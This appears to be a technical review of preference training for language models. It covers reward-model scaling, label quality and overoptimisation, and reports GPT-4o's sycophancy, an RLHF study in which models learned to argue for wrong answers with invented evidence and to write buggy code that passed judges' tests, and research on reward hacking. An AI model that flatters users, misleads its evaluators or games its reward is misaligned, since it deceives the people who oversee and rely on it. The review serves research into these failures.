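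OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the sycophancy in its GPT‑4o update. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the user results were positive. It finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

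OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and because it changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the feedback buttons. The user trial's failure to catch the problem is more informative. The model was partly trained on users' approval, and the trial also measured users' approval. A test with the same bias as the training signal will usually fail to detect that bias.

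### Answers that are hard to judge

Training might also make labellers less accurate by producing wrong answers that are more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with checkable answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and had people judge answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. The 35 freelancers who judged the first task could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The 10 students with Python experience who judged the second could run the program and had ten minutes for each one. Judges earned more money for correct judgements.

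For the question task, the researchers trained once against a reward model built for that task and once against a general reward model fitted to public chatbot comparisons. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their human judges, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

| Training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
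|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, judges' accuracy fell below chance. Judges used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so reduced effort does not explain the drop. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a judge wrote.

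In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs caused much of this. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward a convincing argument without being able to check it. The software also cut the passage so short that, in more than 85% of cases, the model being trained could not have worked out the right answer. When Chandna's team supplied full passages, replaced the old model with a newer one and had it reason before answering, training with the general reward raised accuracy above 70%. Wen's team replied that many training systems shorten text, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source.

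Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and did not test human judges. When they again shortened and hid the passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result therefore depends on details of the set-up. The human measurements are still good evidence that persuasive wrong answers can fool motivated people who have a few minutes to judge them, but poor evidence of how often ordinary preference training produces such answers. The programming result has held up better, since the software cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, but its reward came from two easy tests rather than a model of human preferences.

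### A limit that more labels cannot remove

Shared error sets a second limit on preference training, separate from the number of labels. Call the reward that people would endorse after careful thought, with the relevant facts, the true reward. The labellers' reward is the one that would best predict what they actually choose. The reward model's total error then has two parts:

true reward − reward model's score = (true reward − labellers' reward) + (labellers' reward − reward model's score)

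Collecting more labels of the same kind reduces only the random error in them. Even with unlimited labels, a perfect reward model would predict all of the labellers' tendencies, including their preference for flattering answers.

In their experiments on overoptimisation, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward and had it produce the labels, so the labels were correct by definition. Their results can show the effect of having too few labels, but not the effect of biased ones. Having people judge a model's outputs has a similar weakness if the same people supplied the training labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper that used labels bought from Scale AI, called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because a good result shows only that training has fitted those people's judgements.

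One objection is that people may have no settled preference for a reward model to get wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labellers often make up a judgement on the spot, especially on questions about values. When rating a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one person gave it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. For such questions the true reward may be undefined. But whether a program works is a matter of fact, so a labeller who approves a broken one has made a mistake.

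### Getting better labels

Developers can reduce shared error, because many of the mistakes come from how they ask for labels. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of this increase may not reflect better accuracy, because discussion can also spread one person's mistake to everyone else. The team had labellers write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that people miss once they know what the post says. The team also repeated one standard type of comparison in most batches to check whether labellers' standards were drifting, and found little change.

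*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluations that control for length to counter the preference for long answers, and fact-checking and expert labels to counter confident mistakes. Outsiders can rarely tell how well developers apply these measures. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that companies normally keep their labelling instructions private, so nobody else can check whether a model reflects them.

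Instructions can also change how people turn their goals into choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using short clips of a vehicle moving on a grid. The vehicle lost a point per move, gained one per coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. A person comparing two clips might choose the one that earned more points or the one with better driving decisions, and these can differ when a well-driven clip ends before the goal. Most learning methods assume that people add up the points. If people judge the decisions instead, the method learns the wrong reward even though their choices were sensible.

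The researchers tried three ways to make people's choices follow a chosen rule more closely. Showing people the relevant totals worked well, but a developer could calculate those totals only by already knowing the true reward. Training people to follow the rule also worked well, and rewording the question helped in some cases at almost no cost. But when trained people moved to a new task, training in one of the rules had no detectable effect, possibly because the work was tiring. The benefit for chatbots is also uncertain, because most labels concern single answers, for which the competing rules mostly lead to the same choice. The benefit could be greater for agents, whose work consists of many decisions.

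Labellers can also use AI to help them judge. A language model might point out flaws in an answer, write tests for a program, break a large task into smaller ones, or debate another model while a person decides which is right. These aids directly address the problem in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where judges ran out of time or wrote tests that were too easy. Wen and colleagues caution that most research on such aids has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, and they name only one study that has, which was on AI-written critiques.

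## How reward-model accuracy grows with labels and model size

To decide how many labels to buy and how large a reward model to train on them, developers usually look at accuracy on comparisons held out of training. Accuracy is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the labeller chose. Guessing would get half the pairs right. Even a perfect reward model would score well below 100%, because labellers disagree. If they are right 83% of the time, it would match only 83% of their labels.

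### The first measurements

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8%, and doubling the number of labels raised it by 1.1%. If these are percentage points, going from 8,000 labels to 64,000 adds just over 3 points. Another 5 points would take about 1.5 million labels in total, if the trend continued that far. Making the model eight times as large would also add about 5 points, without more labels.

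The shortage of labels was not severe for this task, since the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was nearly as accurate as a single person. The team also had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. It did so for 82.8% of edits, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit also shortened the summary, the figures were 62.6% and 76.4%, which shows that the model was biased towards longer summaries despite its good average.

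Gao and colleagues trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from their gold reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did barely better than chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need much less data to pass the threshold, although the team noted that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this. The threshold is unlikely to be universal, since Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots successfully with 700 comparisons.

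Gao and colleagues also tested whether a developer could reuse old labels instead of buying new ones. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the gold reward, while training on four times as much data helped substantially. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) later found some benefit from reusing data. It introduced a test in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. One of the paper's 8-billion-parameter reward models scored 60.0 after one pass through its training data, 63.5 after two and 61.9 after three. A second pass can therefore help, but it does not replace collecting new labels.

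### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. At $1 each, these would have cost $15 million to buy. For each question, they took two answers with different net votes and treated the higher one as preferred. They chose StackExchange after comparing 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, because its pairs gave the most accurate reward models. Pairs separated by one or two votes worked about as well as pairs separated by more than ten. Pairs from the mathematics site alone did nearly as well on general tests as pairs from the whole network.

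The team trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and followed their loss on 12 test sets of three kinds.

- **Flawed answers.** Some test answers contained planted factual errors, and others were well written but off the point or incomplete. The loss fell as a power law in the number of training pairs, at every model size.
- **Questions with known answers.** These covered programming, mathematics, factual knowledge and following exact instructions. The smallest model improved on none of the six test sets. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion model improved on all six.
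- **Subjective preferences.** The labels came from users of Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare chatbots), from the trained annotators of HelpSteer2, and from GPT-4. The loss soon stopped falling or even rose, and the 72-billion model did no better than the 7-billion one.

The last result matters most for preference training, because no program can check whether people like a reply.

Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style. Their models relied heavily on length early in training, when the reward model was right on 82% of validation pairs in which voters had chosen the longer answer but only 57% of pairs in which they had chosen the shorter. Accuracy on the second group then rose steadily while accuracy on the first held. A model that comes to rely less on length will do worse on a test whose judges like long answers, even if it improves at everything else.

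To test this, the researchers allowed for style when predicting each test label:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(α × score gap + β × style gap)

The score gap is the difference between the two rewards. The style gap covers differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages, each with its own weight. The researchers fitted these weights to the test labels, so a reward model's measured accuracy no longer fell because it weighted formatting differently from the judges. After this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it was still slightly worse. More training data still brought no improvement.

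Style therefore seems to have hidden the benefit of larger models, but it does not explain why more votes failed to help. The HelpSteer2 results also showed no benefit from more data, and correcting for style hardly changed them. Disagreement among judges may be part of the reason. If people split 60–40 on a pair, the lowest possible average loss is 0.673, against 0.693 for a model that always predicts 50–50, so there is little room to improve. But disagreement alone would make the loss level off rather than rise. A rise suggests that the forum's voters and the test's judges want different things, or that the model is becoming overconfident.

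Another experiment supports the idea of different tastes, and suggests that whether more forum data helps with subjective preferences depends on whose preferences they are. The team had its reward models choose the best of 256 answers and gave the winners to two AI judges. Arena Hard's judge, which is instructed to value concise answers, rated the choices higher as the training data grew to about 10 million pairs. AlpacaEval's judge, which is asked only for the best output from a human perspective, rated the 72-billion-parameter model's choices highest after just 600,000 pairs.

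### Forum votes before bought labels

A reward model can also be trained first on forum votes and then on a smaller set of labels made for the purpose. Wang and colleagues tried this with three datasets for the second stage. They describe all three as human preferences, but only the smallest, HelpSteer2, clearly fits that description. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists the other two, UltraFeedback and the RLHFlow project's data, among sources that language models largely labelled. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's style-corrected accuracy without and with the forum stage.

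| Test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users' preferences | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Known answers (average of five tests) | 65.5% → 70.8% | 68.0% → 71.6% | 73.5% → 74.8% |
| Spotting flawed answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

With the forum stage, 7,000 human labels gave better results on all three rows than 100,000 UltraFeedback labels did without it. The advantage shrinks as the second dataset grows, and almost disappears at 800,000 pairs. It also depends on model size. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the forum stage added only about one point to the average on known answers, whichever dataset followed. For both models, it improved the prediction of people's preferences by at most two points. Votes can thus replace many of the labels needed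 to train a reward model to recognise correct answers, but fewer of those needed to train it to predict what people like.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, used no preference labels in the first stage of training. They showed a reward model three answers to the same prompt, two from one language model and one from another, and trained it to score the pair from the same model higher. They then used people's rankings to teach it which differences matter. Performance followed a power law in the amount of computing used. Their 7-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points at predicting preferences. The comparison is uneven because their method scores an answer by its similarity to a reference answer, which somebody has to supply, whereas WorldPM needs only the prompt and the answer.

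### More labels or better ones

The Skywork team collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set, and language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Whenever the reward model misjudged pairs in the human-checked set, the software fetched more pairs like them. After eight rounds, the reward models and language models sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs with no further human work. The main filter checked that a pair's original label matched the preference predicted by a reward model trained only on human-checked labels.

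The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues also ranked the Skywork model first, with 84.1, on RewardBench 2, which came out too late in the project for the model to have been designed for it.

In an early version of the project, with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave a reward model no better than the one trained on the small starting set. Adding curated pairs kept improving performance, and about 290,000 of them, 1.8% of the total, were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Reversing the labels of the discarded pairs and adding them back also improved the results, so many of those labels had probably been wrong rather than just noisy.

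The team also compared ways of checking labels, but only in the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for filtering by people, and how the people worked made a large difference.

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
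| Also search engines, AI assistants and a full set of rules | 74.2 |

The three groups of annotators had different sets of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain in the second row may be due to chance. The gain in the last row is too large to be chance, but it came from people working with AI tools, so it is evidence for careful checking more than for unaided human judgement.

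Malik and colleagues also found that label quality matters, but they found more benefit from quantity. They trained reward models on 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset or on 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The smaller dataset gave scores 0.8 to 4 points higher with all five starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Combining the datasets improved the score further in every case, and training on only part of either dataset made results worse. More labels still help when they are good enough, especially when they cover different skills. The Skywork pairs helped most with safety and keeping to the question, and the GPT-4o pairs helped most with factual accuracy.

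Larger reward models still score higher. Skywork's four reward models built on Qwen3, all trained on the same data, averaged 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion. The gain is a little over 2 points per doubling, close to what Stiennon's team found, although the tests are different. The choice of starting model can matter as much as size. Malik and colleagues gained 4.0 points by replacing an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model with a 70-billion one, and 4.6 by replacing the 8-billion Tulu model with a Llama model of the same size that was trained differently.

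### High accuracy does not guarantee a good policy

All these results measure how well a reward model judges a fixed set of answers, but developers want to know how good a policy it will train. Aouad and colleagues measured the policy's gain directly, with 600 to 300,000 simulated comparisons. Malik and colleagues tested how closely reward-model accuracy is related to policy quality by using 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table gives the best checkpoint from each run.

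| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with training prompts like the policy's | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak ones of the same kind | 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

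The test identified very bad reward models, but among the nine in the first row, a difference of almost 19 points in accuracy made no visible difference to the policy. The reward model with the highest score of all, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1. Other tests of reward models had the same problem, as do tests of language models used as judges. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges had similar test scores, but training against one improved the policy and training against the other made it worse.

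Liu and colleagues attribute the general difficulty to a shift in distribution. Optimisation moves the policy towards answers that may have been rare or absent in the test pairs, so accuracy on those pairs does not guarantee accuracy on the new answers. Results from best-of-n sampling fit this explanation. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers, which keeps the KL divergence from the original model below 1.84 nats, and found a correlation of 0.87 between test scores and results. The three Llama-based models, which did badly with PPO, gave the best results of the 17 with this method.

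The shift is probably not the only cause. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies against 13 reward models and used another reward model to supply the gold reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training, so unfamiliar prompts cannot explain the weak correlation.

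In their alternative explanation, reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely at a rate that depends on both how far its reward exceeds the average and how likely it already is. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 but is rare, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and is common, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The policy first shifts to giving the mediocre answer almost every time, and can keep doing so for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would score lower on an accuracy test, but the policy would reach the best answer sooner. Shang and colleagues proved this for a simplified policy with a single prompt.

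Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards. A reward model could rank every pair correctly while giving all answers nearly the same score, which would leave the policy with little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not produce stronger policies. Shang and colleagues tried a revised measure that doesn't penalise a wrong ranking when the worse answers still score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the outcome better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the outcome also stayed below 0.4.

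A more direct check is to measure how accurate the reward is on the policy's own answers during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for 25,600 answers per run, using questions with known solutions. The reward was an estimated probability that the answer was correct. Although the researchers had calibrated it only on answers from four other models, it differed from the true rate of correct answers by an average of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge. The average reward also never rose above the policy's real accuracy. A reward can therefore remain reliable as the policy changes, at least for a small model on questions of this kind. The check requires an answer key, so for open-ended questions people would have to label the policy's new answers.

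## What happens to true quality as a model is optimised against a reward model

As a policy earns higher scores from a reward model, the quality of its answers usually rises and then falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained summarisation policies under a range of KL penalties, which let some move much further from the reference policy than others, and had people judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but a lot made them worse. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

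A few human-judged points show that quality peaks, but a developer needs to know where the peak will be for the next model. Gao and colleagues tried to predict this in 2022 by fitting formulas to the whole curve, and many later studies reuse their method or test their formulas.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues decided that human labels would cost too much. Optimisation often changes quality only slightly, so each point on the curve needs many comparisons, and fitting a formula takes many points. Measuring how often people prefer one policy to another, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes 2,500 comparisons. A hundred such points would take 250,000 comparisons, or $250,000 at $1 each, not counting the labels needed to train the reward models.

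They therefore replaced people with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. The experiment had four steps.

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold reward model scored both answers, and the software always recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the team held back 10% for testing.
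3. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000.
4. They optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold reward model.

The scores were shifted so that the reference policy's average was 0, and the gold scores were scaled to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

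The paper gives an example for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer the proxy chose | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
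| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Adding more samples never lowers the best proxy reward, but the gold reward goes up and down. The gold reward follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many prompts.

### The two formulas

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and R the gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

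Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how much early optimisation improves the answers, and β describes how quickly the returns shrink. Both are fitted to the data. This β is not the weight of a KL penalty, for which researchers use the same letter. Dividing each formula by d gives the average gain per unit of d. For best-of-n, this average starts at α and falls by β with each further unit of d. For reinforcement learning, it equals α at d = 1 and falls by β every time d grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

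If rewards follow a normal distribution, the gain from taking the best of n draws grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. This is because, when n is large, the best draw is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean and the KL divergence is close to log n. Aouad and colleagues proved that, with normally distributed rewards, no policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations, however good its reward model.

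Larger reward models gave better curves for true quality. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, and β fell as size increased. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so larger reward models helped only by lowering β.

The best-of-n formula also predicted new data well. The team chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. The team fitted it to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the complete curves when they chose it. It also cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. Alternatives without this fault either predicted the later part of the curve less accurately or needed an extra coefficient.

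The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which kept rising faster than their fits predicted. This matters because the proxy reward is usually the only score a developer can watch continuously during training.

### Where the peaks are

Both peaks follow from setting the slope of the curve to zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

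The gold reward is back at its starting level at d = α/β, twice as far out. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope of αd − βd log d is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd

The gain is gone at d = exp(α/β), which is e times as far out as the peak.

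For example, suppose best-of-n has the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2. True quality then peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt to reach.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 nats | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 3.16 | 1.16 |
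| 200 billion | 25 nats | 5.00 | 0 |

With coefficients like these, overoptimisation by best-of-n mostly wastes computing power. The first 16 samples bring almost 80% of the possible gain, and going far past the peak lowers true quality only slightly. Losing the whole gain would take 200 billion samples per prompt, which no developer would generate.

Reinforcement learning can do much more damage. Suppose that α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, which are again invented values. The gold reward at 6.25 nats is then 1.04, lower than with best-of-n, but it keeps rising to 1.48 at about 55 nats. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved more slowly per nat but peaked higher. The gain disappears at about 400 nats. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks after 1,000 steps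 would therefore lose all its gain by about step 2,700.

The reinforcement-learning peak is also very sensitive to β. In this example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak reward to 3.0 and moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400. The same change in the best-of-n example raises the peak reward by only a third. A better reward model can therefore help reinforcement learning a great deal, but a small error in the fitted β can also put the predicted peak far from the real one.

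### Labels, policy size and the KL penalty

With the proxy reward model fixed at 12 million parameters, more labels gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. The coefficients followed a clean law in the size of the reward model but not in the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues later found that the height of the peak does follow a clean law in the number of labels. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whether the low loss came from more labels or more parameters, but they found only weak evidence for this. If they are right, a developer could train a larger reward model instead of buying more labels.

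Policy size mattered less than expected in the experiments, which compared only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, so the larger policy did not seem to find the reward model's errors sooner.

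A newer study suggests that policy size can matter more. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their reward models were language models that picked the better of two stories, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold reward. When a 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned first, the 8-billion policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion policy at around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when measurements ended at around step 460. With judges that answered immediately, larger policies did better.

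A larger policy might cover the same KL distance in fewer training steps, although Gao and colleagues' larger policy covered less. Even so, a good stopping point for a small policy may not suit a larger one.

Raychev and colleagues found another case in which the more accurate reward model was worse to train against. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the gold reward model on a fixed set of stories. But policies trained against judges that answered immediately peaked higher in seven of eight matched settings, and they lost less after the peak, an average of 60 Elo points compared with 130. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

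Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalties and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference, much as early stopping would. It also allowed a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Lambert instead states in a textbook that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence but requires more training steps. Gao's team warned that their result might depend heavily on the training settings, so the question is still open.

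A penalty can also be too strong. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty weights from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the smallest gave the highest gold rating. By their smoothed estimates, every policy reached its best rating after moving less than about 1 nat. The strongest penalty had evidently restricted the policy long before overoptimisation was a risk.

### Training without a separate reward model

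Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference labels. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β), with β now the weight of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. A developer can therefore put this expression into the usual reward-model loss and train the policy directly. The implicit reward for each answer then measures how much more likely the policy makes that answer than the reference policy did.

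*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. Their losses depend differently on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but by less and less. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap, and SLiC's stops falling once the gap is wide enough.

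The researchers trained Pythia models (a family of open language models) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tried seven penalty weights for each method and model size, 63 combinations in total. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries of 256 other posts with human-written ones, and the researchers used the share of comparisons the policy won in place of the gold reward.

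All three methods showed the familiar rise and fall in quality as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies peaked after about 23,000 comparisons, a quarter of the data, and training on the other 69,000 made their summaries worse. Each run went through the data only once, so repetition did not cause the decline. The team saw similar curves with another model, Gemma 2, trained on chatbot conversations.

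The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. These results therefore support a rise and fall in d, but do not show which formula is right.

Policy size mattered much more here than in the earlier study. With the same penalty, the 1-billion-parameter policy moved much further from the reference and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with IPO hardly declined. This is probably because the policy in these methods also serves as the reward model, so making it larger improves it in both roles. Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models withstand more optimisation.

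One weakness of the design is that people supplied the training labels but GPT-4 judged the results. If GPT-4's judgments differ from the labellers' preferences, a policy's win rate could fall just because it learned what the labellers preferred. This could explain part of the decline, but not why the win rate rises first.

In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) conclude that true quality consistently rises and then falls across training methods and model sizes, and they call the eventual decline "a structural guarantee". The first claim has good support, but the second is too strong. The largest IPO policies barely declined, and some of the best policies that Raychev and colleagues trained were still at or near their peak when measurement ended. Quality might have declined with more training, but a developer can avoid that by stopping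 in time.

### How well a gold reward represents people

A gold reward model makes hundreds of measurements affordable, but the results are useful only if the model behaves enough like a person. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the same set-up and explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture completely.

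On ordinary pairs of answers, a gold model can match human choices about as often as another person would. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with 75.2% of held-out human labels, while labellers for the Ouyang and Stiennon teams agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time.

Optimised answers are harder to judge because they can be unlike anything in the gold model's training data. In the riddle example, the gold reward model scored the pothole (0.55) above the correct answer, a sponge (0.48). The gold model of Raychev and colleagues agreed with 79% of the votes on human-written stories, but in one of the settings it rated highly, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. A person who read ten of those stories would notice the repetition, but a judge that compares only two at a time cannot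 detect it.

A second AI judge also compared the best stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. The gold model had rated the policies trained with immediate answers higher by 135 points in one setting and 269 in another, which on the usual Elo scale predicts win rates of about 69% and 82%. With the second judge, they won 17 of 40 comparisons (42.5%) and 25 of 40 (62.5%). The samples are small, but they suggest that part of the measured advantage is specific to the gold model.

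The gold model and the proxies may also share errors. Gao and colleagues built both on the same GPT-3 architecture, and they warn that reward models are substantially correlated with one another. If a proxy makes the same errors as the gold model, a policy can exploit them without losing gold reward, and the experiment will show less overoptimisation than people would notice.

Simulated labels may also be too consistent. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared them with about 10,000 human labels. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (66%). But its labels did not vary as human ones do, and the team found that using them could lead to qualitatively different results from using human labels, especially on overoptimisation.

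The team then used 13 simulated annotators, with different models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of the labels at random. Win rates now rose and fell as they did with human labels. The team's training methods also ranked in nearly the same order as with human data, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A simulation can therefore be a good guide to which method is better, if its labels are as inconsistent as people's.

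Gao and colleagues used labels with no random error because random errors had made their results noisier. A reward model trained on the same number of human labels would probably be less accurate, so true quality would peak earlier and at a lower level.

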